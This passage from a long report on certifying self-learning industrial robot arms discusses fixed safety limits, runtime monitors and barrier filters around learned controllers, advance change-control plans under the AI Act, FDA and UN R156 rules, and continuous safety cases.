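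An arm whose detector learns on site could not get a certificate under this view. The manufacturer could switch the learning off and have the arm send images back for central retraining, which would make it the second variant. Workers in an unusual factory might then be less safe until the next release.

A mathematical guarantee might eventually soften this result. *Provably Safe Model Updates* proposes calculating a region of parameter values in which a model is certain to meet a given specification, and moving any update that falls outside the region back into it. A region containing only the original parameters is trivially valid but effectively prohibits updates, as those who would certify one fixed version want. A larger region would let the detector learn, but the guarantee would cover only what engineers had specified, and nobody can yet define mathematically what every worker looks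 like.

By contrast, the model that chooses the arm's grip could keep learning on site under DGUV Test's third principle, as long as nothing it learned could make the arm move too fast for the detector to stop it in time.

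## The case for certifying fixed limits around a learning system

DGUV Test would let the gripping model keep learning because something other than the model stops the arm in time. A whole certificate could be based on this arrangement. The assessor would examine conventional limits on the arm's speed, force, working area and stopping, but not the learned model. The model could then change every night, because nothing it learned could take the arm outside those limits.

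Certifying fixed limits would remove the main disadvantage of certifying one fixed version. A manufacturer could install a better gripping model as soon as it was ready, because the safety evidence would not depend on that model. The approach also relies on work engineers already know how to do, such as calculating braking distances, which they have done for decades.

The Machinery Regulation partly supports certifying fixed limits around a learning system, because section 1.2.1 of Annex III lets a self-evolving machine learn within its defined task and movement space. Mattiuzzo and colleagues relied on the same idea when they accepted a learning vehicle with conventional collision protection.

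### A learned controller with a simple fallback

Engineers call the usual design the Simplex architecture. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts:

- The high-performance controller runs the machine by default. It may be a neural network, and nobody has to guarantee its behaviour.
- The safe controller is much simpler, and often does no more than bring the machine to a halt.
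- The safety monitor reads the state of the machine and switches to the safe controller when continuing would be dangerous. It switches back once the danger has passed.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that the two controllers do not have to be equally capable. The robot arm's safe controller needs to brake but never has to pick up a casting, so an assessor can hope to verify it completely.

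The learned part must also be unable to interfere with the monitor or the safe controller. Nesti and colleagues ran all three on one chip but divided it with a hypervisor, a program that keeps systems on the same hardware separate. The neural network ran under Linux on one side, and the monitor and safe controller ran on the other. If the network crashed, answered too late or came under attack, the monitor could still switch it off. An arm that learns on site needs this separation even more, because it must not be able to change its own limits as it learns.

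Engineers developed the Simplex architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while a system was running, so it suits manufacturer updates as well as on-site learning. Nesti and colleagues tried their version on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and found that the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned part.

### The check before each movement

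If the monitor waits to switch until the arm has crossed into the aisle, the safe controller can only stop the arm in the wrong place. The monitor must therefore permit only states from which the safe controller can bring the machine to a safe stop without the machine leaving its limits.

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues apply this condition to robot arms in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). At each check, their program adds a complete braking movement to the end of the next short movement that the learned controller has requested. If the combination is safe from start to finish, the arm makes the requested movement. If not, it carries out the braking movement from the last combination that passed.

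Suppose the example arm must not reach past the edge of the aisle. It moves at 1 metre per second, needs 15 centimetres to brake, and checks its position a hundred times a second, so it travels 1 centimetre between checks. When the gripper is 16.5 centimetres from the edge, the learned model outputs a command to move another centimetre at full speed. That would leave 15.5 centimetres, which is enough to brake, so the arm moves. At the next check, the same command would leave only 14.5 centimetres, so the arm brakes and stops half a centimetre short of the edge.

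The proof works by induction. The arm starts at rest, which is safe. After that, it either makes a movement that ends with a verified way to stop, or is already stopping in a verified way. The proof holds however the learned model chooses its requests. If the model learns to swing castings at 1.5 metres per second, the arm needs about 34 centimetres to brake, so the monitor steps in earlier. Because the proof depends on the brakes, the manufacturer has to calculate the braking distance for the heaviest casting and for worn brakes.

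People are harder to deal with than the edge of an aisle because they move. Thumm and colleagues calculate every place a person's body could reach before the arm has stopped, assuming that no part of the body moves faster than 1.6 metres per second. The arm may proceed only if it will stay out of that region or move too slowly there to injure anyone. The safe speed depends on the kind of contact. According to experiments they cite, a person free to move away can safely withstand up to twenty times the force that is safe for someone trapped. A limit for the example arm would therefore have to be much stricter near the bench, where it could crush a hand, than in the open.

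### Control barrier functions

A monitor that only switches between two controllers can be abrupt. Many researchers instead use a filter that adjusts each command by as little as possible. The most common kind relies on a control barrier function, written h, which measures the safety margin. It is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter permits only commands that satisfy this inequality:

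$$\dot{h}(x,a) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

Here x is the state of the machine, a is the command, and $\dot{h}$ is how fast the margin would grow or shrink under that command. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and increases with it. The margin may shrink, but the maximum allowed rate falls as the margin gets smaller and is zero at the limit.

For the arm, h could be the distance to the aisle in metres and α could be twice that distance per second. The arm may then approach the aisle at 1 metre per second from half a metre away, but at only 0.2 metres per second from 10 centimetres. If the learned model outputs a speed of 0.5 metres per second towards the aisle at 10 centimetres, the filter reduces that speed to 0.2 and leaves any sideways movement unchanged.

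The inequality guarantees safety only if the machine can always obey it. If the designer had set α to ten times the distance, the filter would allow 1 metre per second at 10 centimetres from the edge, although the arm needs 15 centimetres to stop. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *X-Safe* that a barrier function offers no formal guarantee unless someone has proved that the system will stay within it. An assessor would need to see that proof as well as the formula.

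*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a drawback of each design. Filters can chatter, meaning their corrections alternate rapidly. A Simplex design confines the learned controller to states from which engineers have proved the fallback can recover, and a cautious proof may cover far fewer states than are safe.

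### Experiments with learned robot controllers

Researchers have recently put such limits around vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a barrier function to keep a real arm's gripper away from an obstacle in its direct path while the arm put a sponge into a basket and, in a second task, closed a drawer. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, also protected the wrist and forearm, and used moving obstacles. Beaudin and colleagues limited a learned controller that takes camera images but not written instructions. Before each movement, their program tested about a thousand nearby arm positions in a simulator, marked out a region almost free of collisions, and shortened any movement that would have left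 it.

| Experiment | Runs with a collision, without and with the limit | Tasks completed, without and with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, sponge | 100% and 0% | 30% and 5% |
| Huang and colleagues, drawer | 100% and 0% | 45% and 5% |
| Agarwal, simulation | 65.6% and 27.3% | 62.9% and 61.4% |
| Agarwal, real arm | 11 of 16 and 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 and 11 of 16 |
| Beaudin and colleagues, real arm | 100% and 0% | 52% and 44% |

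The figures from Huang and colleagues are for π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, before Huang's team changed its training. In Agarwal's simulation, pushing the obstacle more than a millimetre counted as a collision.

The limits prevented many collisions, and all of them in two of the three works. The reduction in completed tasks varied much more. Huang and colleagues attribute their large reduction to the filter pushing the arm into positions that were absent from the model's training. They then trained the model on the same number of demonstrations but with more varied routes, and it completed 65 to 90 percent of the tasks with the filter on, still without a collision. With the filter off, the retrained models avoided collisions in only 65 to 80 percent of runs of the sponge task, and in 35 to 50 percent when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

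This is good evidence for dividing the work between a learned model and a fixed limit. Better training made the robot more useful but could not replace the filter. The researchers also changed the model without changing the filter, as a manufacturer would want to do after a sale.

A limit can also change the robot's speed without changing its path. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, simulated three tasks with an object moving around the table. The learned controller succeeded 91 percent of the time without protection, 4 percent with a barrier function that steered it aside, and about 70 percent when the safety system only braked along the intended path. Braking works well if the person or object eventually moves away, but the arm stays stopped if the obstacle doesn't move.

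None of these models kept learning during the tests, so the experiments do not directly test the claim that a limit holds whatever a model learns. In the closest test, Beaudin and colleagues replaced the model with a human operator who deliberately steered the arm towards obstacles, and the limit kept the arm from hitting them. An operator trying to cause a collision is a harder test than a model that has merely learned unsafe behaviour. Still, 16 or 25 runs are too few to justify a certificate, and the case for fixed limits rests mainly on the proofs.

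### When the limit depends on a camera

The proofs depend on accurate position measurements. Conventional sensors in the arm's joints can measure its speed and position, so limits on those are straightforward to certify. A limit on its distance from people also requires a way to detect them. Thumm and colleagues assume that any error in a person's measured position stays within a known bound, and they used a motion-tracking system to meet this condition in their experiments. A learned detector that fails to detect a worker breaks this assumption.

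Agarwal measured how much less protection the filter gives when sensing is imperfect. In one set of simulations, the arm disturbed the obstacle in 18.4 percent of runs when the filter received the obstacle's exact shape and position, and in 22.4 percent when it relied on cameras. In 6 of 624 runs, the software that identified the obstacle picked the wrong object and the filter protected that one instead, an error that is not visible in the average collision rate.

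This objection is serious for the example arm, because its protective device is the learned detector, and a limit that relies on the detector would still depend on learned behaviour. Supporters can answer that the manufacturer should use a laser scanner to enforce the separation distance. The camera could then slow the arm earlier than the scanner would, but never later, so the detector could keep learning without weakening the limit. The factory would lose some output, because the scanner would also stop the arm for a passing trolley that the camera could have distinguished from a person.

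That design is sound wherever a scanner works. But it works by taking the safety function away from the learned detector, so it does not help a manufacturer that chose a camera because nothing else would work on that factory floor. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the monitor-and-fallback idea to perception, and recommends backing up learned components with different algorithms or types of sensor instead of identical copies. A second sensor might well catch many of the people the first one misses, but somebody would still have to establish how many both would miss, which is a question about detector reliability rather than limits.

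### Robots that cannot simply stop

The example arm is bolted to the floor, so it is usually safe once it has stopped, but a robot that walks on two legs falls over if its power is cut mid-step. Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). The paper describes a test cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid robot carried small cubes between two stations beside a conveyor.

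The researchers surrounded the humanoid robot with conventional safety equipment, including a light curtain, an emergency stop button and a safety controller. In a comparable Siemens system for ordinary machines, two switches at the end of the chain cut the power, and the whole chain reaches performance level e. The humanoid cell has no such switches. Instead, the safety controller sends a radio message, and the robot's balancing software brings it to a standstill. Nobody has established how often that software fails, so the researchers claim no performance level for the complete system.

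Researchers interrupted the robot's communication in four different ways over twelve trials, and each time the robot came to a balanced stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. A robot with one foot in the air generally has to finish its step before it can stop. The researchers put the longest total reaction and stopping time for the light curtain at about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers nearly 1.8 metres in that time, and the workspace was only 3 metres long.

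The monitor for a walking robot therefore has to recognise the states from which the robot can still stop without falling. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to do this using simulated stops. At its most cautious setting, the network identified 99.4 percent of the states from which stopping would fail, but raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the safe ones. At the most permissive setting they report, it raised a false alarm in about 1 percent of the safe states but missed more than 18 percent of the dangerous ones. On a real robot, it identified 94 percent of the dangerous states and raised a false alarm in 30 percent of the safe ones.

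Sun and colleagues argue that exceeding 99 percent satisfies SIL 2, a reliability grade for safety systems. This claims too much, because the figure comes from simulated states and accuracy changed when they made the simulated floor more or less slippery than usual. On a less slippery floor, the share of dangerous states the network caught fell from 89 to 75 percent. Three of the paper's Siemens researchers also wrote the later paper on the fail-passive gap, which concludes that such a monitor cannot by itself support a certifiable reliability figure. The monitor in Sun and colleagues' paper is a learned model, so the assessor again has to judge a neural network.

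A conventional proof would avoid this, but it may be a long way off. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), verifying large enough safe regions for complex machines that make and break contact with their surroundings remains an open problem. A walking robot is one such machine, since its feet make and break contact with the floor at each step.

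The law is also written for machines that can usually do without power once stopped. Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires a normal stop to end with cutting the energy supply to the actuators. It allows an operational stop with the power on if the machine monitors and maintains the stop. An emergency stop may also trigger protective movements, such as finishing a step. But a failure of the power supply must not lead to a hazardous situation. A humanoid that collapses on somebody when its battery fails would have difficulty meeting this requirement, however good its monitor is.

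The corresponding problem for the example arm is the casting it holds. Annex III requires that the machine not drop or throw a piece it is holding, even during a power failure. The designer can solve this mechanically, for instance with a gripper that springs hold closed when the power goes off. A trapped hand needs a different solution, because an arm that stops while pressing it against the bench keeps pressing. The fallback then has to move the arm away, so the assessor has to verify a movement as well as a stop.

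### What tight limits cost

Even a limit that works perfectly may make a machine too slow to be worth buying. In Beaudin and colleagues' hardware test, successful runs averaged 97 seconds with the limit and 54 without it. The choice of fallback also affects how often the machine finishes its task. In simulation, their controller completed 66 percent of its tasks with a fallback that moved the arm away from obstacles, but only 44 percent with one that just stopped, because the arm got stuck. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that a robot jittered in front of an obstacle without finishing its task, and that sometimes a robot avoided one obstacle and then hit the next.

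Part of this loss is misleading, because a robot that knocks something over before putting the sponge in the basket still counts as completing its task, though a factory would not want that result. Huang and colleagues' unfiltered robot never completed a task without a collision, so the filtered robot's 5 percent was an improvement. In one group of simulated tasks, the filter in *VLPSA* (2026) lowered the overall success rate but nearly doubled the rate of success without a collision.

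The remaining loss gives manufacturers a reason to set generous limits, and standards do not settle every case. According to Thumm and colleagues, the reduced speed of 0.25 metres per second specified in ISO 10218 can still produce unsafe contact forces if the robot is heavy, and it is suitable only for blunt shapes. An arm carrying a sharp-edged casting may need a lower limit. The manufacturer would have to justify that limit in the risk assessment, and a customer may prefer a competitor's arm with a higher one.

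### Harm within the limits

A robot can cause an accident without moving too fast or entering a forbidden area. Perlo and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Each movement could be slow, gentle and inside the permitted area, and the glass would still slide off and break. The robot from ISO 13482 that takes drain cleaner from the cupboard instead of water could also stay within every limit on speed and force. Beaudin and colleagues leave even spilled liquids to future work, because their method needs a quick test for whether a position is safe.

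Section 1.2.1 goes further than the usual limits because it confines the machine to a defined task as well as a defined space. A few lines of ordinary code can check whether a gripper has crossed a boundary, but checking whether the robot is still doing its defined task may require recognising objects and interpreting an instruction, and the programs that can do this are learned models.

Manufacturers can often limit the task physically instead. If only castings come down the conveyor and the example arm can reach only the bench, it has little opportunity to hand anyone the wrong object, far less than a robot that helps in a kitchen.

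## The case for approving future changes in advance

Fixed limits let a gripping model change freely, but they are less useful for the camera detector that keeps the robot arm away from people. The detector will sometimes need correcting. A notified body could approve corrections before the manufacturer makes them, instead of assessing each one while the detector goes on missing people. The manufacturer sets out what it may change, which tests a new version must pass and what happens if one fails. The notified body assesses this plan and the organisation that will carry it out. The manufacturer may then install any version that meets the plan's terms.

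Much of an assessor's work is the same each time a detector is retrained. The assessor has to check that the test images resemble the people in real factories, that the developers did not train on those images, and that the results meet a threshold. The requirements for these checks can be settled once, in advance. A threshold that the manufacturer accepted a year earlier is also harder to relax when an important customer is waiting for the new version. Small repairs would not have to wait for the next paid approval.

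The drawback of approving changes in advance is that the assessor vouches for versions it has never seen. Whether that is reasonable depends on how specific the plan is and whether the company follows it.

### Article 43(4) of the AI Act

*Article 43* of the AI Act contains a rule of this kind. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. But if the system continues to learn after sale, changes to it and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation under point 2(f) of Annex IV. The provider must also describe there the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant as it changes.

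The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble, is a little stricter because it also requires the first assessment to have covered the changes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the regulation think tank CERRE, adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, so a provider could not gain the exemption by writing that its system "may change in any way".

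The exemption refers only to systems that continue to learn, which fits the arm that learns on site better than the one its manufacturer updates. A planned update could still avoid reassessment, because the Act's definition of a substantial modification excludes changes foreseen in the first assessment. CERRE calls the breadth of that assessment a strategic choice. A provider that includes many future changes does more work at the start and less later.

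CERRE also recommends that routine updates should not normally count as substantial modifications. Apple and Microsoft, both CERRE members, supported or contributed to the series of papers and would benefit from such a rule, though CERRE says the views are the author's own.

### "Foreseen or planned" in the Machinery Regulation

Article 43 of the AI Act no longer applies to machinery. The AI requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation need not reflect that article, but they must reflect Article 11, which requires the technical documentation to contain everything listed in Annex IV. The Commission could therefore require manufacturers to describe their planned changes without giving them the Article 43 exemption that made doing so worthwhile.

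Manufacturers would then have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification, which covers only changes "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer". This is more generous than the AI Act, because it depends on what the manufacturer foresaw, not on what the assessment covered. On a literal reading, an internal memo from before the sale might be enough to show that a change was foreseen. The definition covers both physical and digital changes, so the same test applies to manufacturer updates and on-site learning.

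Under a type-examination certificate, a manufacturer might be free to install a planned update on 500 robot arms already in use but still have to wait for an addition to the certificate before installing the same file on a new arm leaving the factory. A notified body could try to avoid this by examining the plan together with the type and stating in the certificate that it covers versions within the plan. Annex VII does not mention such a certificate, so a cautious notified body may decline to issue one.

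A plan also cannot allow a learning arm to make hazardous modifications, because section 1.2.1 bans them even if the manufacturer foresaw them.

### Full quality assurance

Full quality assurance (module H) is the procedure in the Regulation that comes closest to approving an organisation instead of a product. To apply, the manufacturer sends a notified body a technical file for one model of each category of machine it intends to make, along with a description of its quality system. The description covers who is responsible for what, how the company controls and verifies its designs, which tests it carries out and which records it keeps. Auditors, at least one of whom must know the technology, visit the company and examine the file. If they approve the system, the company may design and sell machines under it without submitting each new design.

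Suppose the manufacturer of the arm has this approval and retrains the detector on people carrying boxes. Its developers follow the approved design procedure, run the tests and update the risk assessment and technical file. An authorised employee then signs the release. The manufacturer does not have to tell the notified body about any of this beforehand. At its next periodic audit, or on an unannounced visit, the notified body can check the records for that release to see whether the company followed its procedure. If the company issues four releases a year and is audited once, three or four versions may be running in factories before an auditor looks at the first.

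The manufacturer has to report changes to the quality system but not every change to a product. If the quality system includes the limit on how often the detector may miss a person, the manufacturer must tell the notified body of any plan to relax that limit. It may be able to relax the limit without telling anyone if the figure appears only in the detector's technical file. A notified body that takes learned detectors seriously would insist that the limit be part of the quality system before giving its approval.

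An auditor can also confirm that a company followed its procedure without noticing that the procedure is poor. A company may run the same 10,000 test images before every release and sign every form, but never test whether the machine detects a person who is kneeling. Approving the organisation works much better if somebody has also approved the particular tests, and American medical device regulators require both.

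### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed approving changes to medical AI in advance in 2019. Congress gave such plans a basis in law in December 2022, and two years later the agency issued detailed advice, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The FDA's current version of the document dates from August 2025. A manufacturer submits its plan with the application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. In the 2024 version a plan has three parts:

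- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and the performance it expects from them.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance and deliver the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.

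Plans cover changes that would otherwise need a new application. Manufacturers may already make minor changes without one. An update under a plan may alter a device's performance, inputs or use. The FDA accepts both changes that people make by hand and changes that software makes automatically, which the agency calls continuous learning. It recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites.

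A company with an approved plan still needs a quality system. For devices that need the FDA's fullest form of review, the FDA must refuse a plan if the company's manufacturing methods or controls break the quality rules. If a retrained model fails the criteria agreed in the plan, the company will probably need a new application before it can use that model. If it installs the model anyway, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek to have the device seized.

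To keep users informed, the agency also recommends that the labelling state that the device has a plan, and that the manufacturer later describe each change, the data supporting it and the device's current performance.

The FDA writes that most of the applications with plans it has reviewed were for devices that use machine learning, but it does not say how many devices have a plan, how many updates companies have made under their plans, or how often a new version failed its tests. The American experience is therefore good evidence that a regulator can write workable rules for such plans, but it does not yet show that the plans keep people as safe as separate reviews would.

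### Software updates in cars

Vehicle regulators instead require a carmaker to have a management system for software updates before it can get approval for a type of vehicle. This rule, *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), comes from the UNECE, the United Nations body that sets technical rules for vehicles, and has been in force since January 2021. According to the software company itemis, the carmaker must assess for each update whether the existing approval still holds or needs an extension. This applies to updates made in a workshop as well as those sent over the air.

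The regulation has the carmaker sort future changes and send those that affect the approval back to the authority, whereas the FDA can approve changes in advance. To make this possible, the software relevant to an approval carries an identification number defined by the carmaker. The certification company UL explains that this number is needed to establish a vehicle's current software configuration. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a summary of a document on the amended rules, states that an update to cars already on the road needs such a number for every type approval the carmaker assesses in the process, unless the carmaker plans no software updates for the system concerned.

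The numbering would be easy to apply to manufacturers' updates to machinery. An inspector could use a number on the arm's display to identify which version of the detector was running and find its test report.

The FDA's three-part plan would also transfer to machinery, with two difficulties. First, the Machinery Regulation doesn't specify what a plan must contain, so notified bodies could accept very different ones. Second, manufacturers would have more trouble learning about errors. A hospital often finds out later whether a scan showed a tumour, so it can tell the manufacturer when the software was wrong. If the arm's detector misses a worker who walks on unharmed, nobody finds out unless another sensor detected the worker.

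### A change plan for the arm's detector

The plan below shows what a notified body might approve for the arm that receives manufacturer updates. The numbers are invented, and no standard sets them. A miss means the system does not respond within 0.15 seconds of a person coming within two metres. These are the reaction time and distance used earlier to work out where the arm must begin to brake.

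| Part of the plan | Terms |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining the existing detector to improve how it registers postures, clothing, loads and lighting that the risk assessment already covers |
| Changes outside the plan | A different camera or kind of model, a faster arm, a shorter slowing distance, outdoor use |
| Data | Training images from customers' factories, with two people checking each label. Test recordings from other factories, kept by staff who do not train the detector |
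| Tests | 50,000 recorded approaches: 10,000 each of people walking upright, crouching, kneeling, carrying boxes and moving in dim light. Then 200 approaches by a test dummy to a complete arm |
| Acceptance thresholds | No more misses in total than the version the notified body examined, and at most three more in any group. The complete arm stops in time in all 200 approaches |
| Release | Ten arms at reduced speed for two weeks, each with a laser scanner to record people the detector misses. Then all other arms |
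| Rollback | Every arm keeps the previous version. If the scanners record more than three misses, the manufacturer restores that version within 24 hours |

Suppose the version that the notified body examined missed 24 people in the recordings: ten carrying boxes, five in dim light, four crouching, four kneeling and one walking upright. Eight months after the sale, the retrained version misses three people carrying boxes and nine kneeling. The other groups are unchanged, so the total falls to 22. A plan that limited only the total would allow the retrained version. This version fails under the terms in the table because it misses five more kneeling people than the original. The manufacturer can add images of kneeling people and try again, or ask the notified body for a new assessment.

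The margin of three in each group allows for luck, since an equally good version will do slightly better on some groups and slightly worse on others. Such a margin would be dangerous if the manufacturer compared each version with the one before it. If every release could miss 5 percent more people than the last, ten releases could raise misses by 63 percent without breaking the plan. The table therefore compares every version with the one the notified body examined. The FDA follows a similar principle when a company seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one that has a plan. The company must use the older device as it was before any changes under the plan. CERRE also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, though it wants regulators to weigh the extra burden.

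The tests cover a complete arm because an update can disturb parts that nobody has changed. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of an operation and passes its score to two others, one that advises on anaesthesia and one that monitors for complications afterwards. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate. But the other two were tested with the old scores and may now perform worse. Similarly, the arm's detector might pass its estimate of a person's distance to the program that sets the speed. If a new version estimates distances slightly differently, the arm may slow down too late even though the detector misses fewer people.

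Rolling back to the old detector also brings back its weakness with people carrying boxes, so the plan should probably require customers to run the arm at reduced speed until a better version is ready.

### Learning on site within the terms of a plan

The plan for the detector works because somebody tests each version before the arms use it, but nobody does this with on-site learning. A plan could permit the arm's detector to adapt to the local light, and in adapting, the detector could also start to treat orange overalls as part of an orange conveyor. The plan would have allowed this kind of change, but neither the manufacturer nor the notified body would have predicted the result.

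Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *AI Agents under EU Law* that high-risk software agents (AI programs that carry out tasks using tools such as email and databases) cannot currently satisfy the AI Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in untraceable ways. They note that, as of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had issued no guidance on behaviour that changes while a system is running, so providers have to judge for themselves where anticipated adaptation ends and substantial modification begins.

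One reply is that drift can be traced if the arm saves every version of its detector together with the images that produced it. But these records would not show in advance what the detector would learn.

A better reply is to build the tests into the arm. Each night the arm trains a candidate version, runs it on the stored recordings and adopts it only if it meets the thresholds. On-site learning becomes a series of very small releases, which at least one regulator allows in principle, since the FDA accepts automatic changes. But the stored recordings come from other factories and may contain no orange overalls in front of an orange conveyor. Frequent testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. If a thousand arms each produced an unacceptable candidate every night and the test wrongly passed one in a hundred, about ten arms would adopt a bad detector each night. A manufacturer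 that releases four versions a year runs that risk only four times a year, and its staff can examine a suspicious result.

The manufacturer can also restrict what the arm may learn. For example, the arm could adjust only the brightness, contrast and colour balance of the image before it reaches a fixed detector, instead of adjusting millions of parameters. With ten permitted values for each setting, there are 1,000 combinations, and running all 50,000 recordings through every one before the sale would be a large but feasible computation. The notified body would then have test results for every state the arm could reach, so the changes would be literally "pre-determined". Such an arm could adapt to new lamps but could not learn to recognise people in unfamiliar overalls, so the manufacturer would still have to collect images of them and release an update under the plan.

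## The case that a certificate issued once is not enough

Nobody can test every state of a robot arm that adjusts millions of parameters on site, so its certificate would depend on an assumption about how it behaves after the tests. Some critics of one-time certification conclude that machines should not rely on learned functions to protect people, or should use them only in addition to conventional devices. Others conclude that assessment should continue for as long as the machine is in use.

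### What a single assessment assumes

Nannini and colleagues explain in their paper on software agents that European product law treats a product's life as a series of separate events, such as a sale or an update, and that the manufacturer demonstrates conformity at one of them. The result remains useful only while the product behaves within the range that was assessed. A system that keeps adapting can gradually leave that range without any event that would prompt someone to reassess it.

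According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft standards for the AI Act accept variation in a system's behaviour if the provider can show that the behaviour stays within the assessed range. Unless the provider can save and replay earlier states of the system, it cannot distinguish ordinary variation from a real change in behaviour, and so cannot show that the system still complies.

Even defining the range is difficult for agents. An agent that has ten tools and takes six steps can combine them in a million ways. The robot arm has far fewer possible actions, but its detector can receive an enormous number of different images.

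The paper dates from April 2026, before the amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable rules. Its central point still applies, because a manufacturer cannot show that it respects the Machinery Regulation's ban on hazardous modifications if it cannot tell whether the detector has become worse. But the argument is only against changes that nobody can trace. Nannini and colleagues recommend continued assessment rather than a ban: saving versions at set intervals, comparing behaviour with the assessed baseline and reassessing the system when it drifts too far.

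### Learned functions only as an addition

The argument for a ban starts from how engineers calculate reliability. They assume that hardware fails at random and that software fails only because of design mistakes. Mattiuzzo and colleagues, from KAN and the federal institute BAuA, pointed out in 2021 that a program can also learn a wrong strategy after its developers have finished. They still accepted a machine-learned decision tree that detects faulty sensors in an aluminium die-casting plant and shuts the plant down, because the tree no longer learns and engineers can read its rules.

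DGUV Test took a stricter position that year. It preferred conventional technology wherever that could do the job, and did not regard AI as a substitute for conventional protective devices. But it said this preference reflected the current state of the art, and that it might have to adapt or abandon the preference as the technology improved.

Safety bodies were still cautious in 2025. Beckers recommended using AI in assistance systems, which do not formally count towards the required risk reduction, so a manufacturer can add one only to a machine that already has the necessary protection. He expected a proof of safety for learned safety functions to become more likely as research and standards advanced. Mirguet (2025), in *IA et SST*, reported that a guide from the French mechanical engineering standards body UNM and a committee of the standards organisation Afnor warned that no AI application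 yet provided a safety function validated by proven methods.

KAN's *Standardization of AI* (2025) allows AI to perform safety functions only if the manufacturer can demonstrate that the AI's wrong decisions do not make the whole system unsafe. If the risk becomes too high during operation, the system must switch to a safe state. If an arm's only safeguard is a camera, overlooking a worker is a wrong decision that leads directly to unsafe behaviour. The manufacturer would therefore need a second protective device, which in practice comes close to a ban. The same condition covers assistance functions that affect safety, so the manufacturer could not avoid it by calling the detector an extra.

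In March 2026, KAN said that AI systems must be safe by design, with organisational measures only as a fallback, but it did not discuss learned safety functions specifically. BAuA does not appear to have published a newer position on them.

The learned parts of a machine still matter to the assessment even if its protective devices do not learn. Mattiuzzo and colleagues discuss a robot that learns how to load pallets within conventional limits on size and weight. The risk assessment has to assume a maximum for how often those limits will be needed, and the learned strategy must not exceed it. Similarly, the example arm's gripping model might learn a route close to the aisle. A laser scanner would then have to stop the arm more often, and it could fail each time.

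A ban might also lead to deaths or injuries. Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021) noted in *AI at work* that learned models can outperform conventional software at recognising objects. Beckers mentions outdoor work, where AI could help machines run safely with few interruptions. Supporters of a ban can answer that adding the learned detector to a conventional device keeps most of the benefit. This is convincing wherever the conventional device works. Where it does not, the remaining options are a fence, a very slow arm or workers who lift the castings themselves. Nobody seems to have compared injuries under these options with injuries under a learned detector, so a ban's effect on injuries is unknown.

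### Safety arguments that change with the evidence

Mattiuzzo and colleagues also considered an alternative to strict proof: a structured argument, often called a safety case or assurance case, of the kind long used in nuclear engineering and aviation. The manufacturer divides the claim that the machine is safe into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For the arm, the smaller claims would cover the brakes, the reaction time and the detector. Mattiuzzo and colleagues objected that somebody must first show that the criteria for a good argument are complete and reliable.

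A conventional safety case describes the machine as sold. In the newer approaches that *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) reviews, evidence from operation can strengthen or weaken individual claims. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use software to calculate confidence in each claim from development evidence and from safety indicators measured in operation. Confidence rises while the indicators show no violations and drops promptly when they show one. They chose this quick reaction over an exact statistical update. They tried the method in simulation, on a function for construction zones that uses a learned model to detect cones.

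On the example arm, the indicator could be the number of people whom a laser scanner registers but the detector misses. Software would do the routine checking, and each miss would lower the confidence in the detector. The manufacturer should count people's approaches to the arm instead of days, because a week in an empty factory provides almost no evidence about the detector. The manufacturer would also have to agree with the notified body on how low the confidence may fall before the arm slows down or somebody reassesses it.

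A safety case could also make it easier to reassess only what has changed. If the detector gets worse, the notified body could examine the new evidence for the claim about its performance and for any claim that depends on it, such as the one about slowing distance. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes work in which monitoring triggers an update to the evidence and a renewed safety evaluation.

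However, the methods are immature. According to *CUBICS* (2026), monitors typically report whether a machine has violated a limit, not how likely it is to fail. They also usually can't use new evidence about one component to update the argument for the whole machine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* says researchers still need to develop rules for updating the evidence.

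### ARC-2: permissions that shrink and grow

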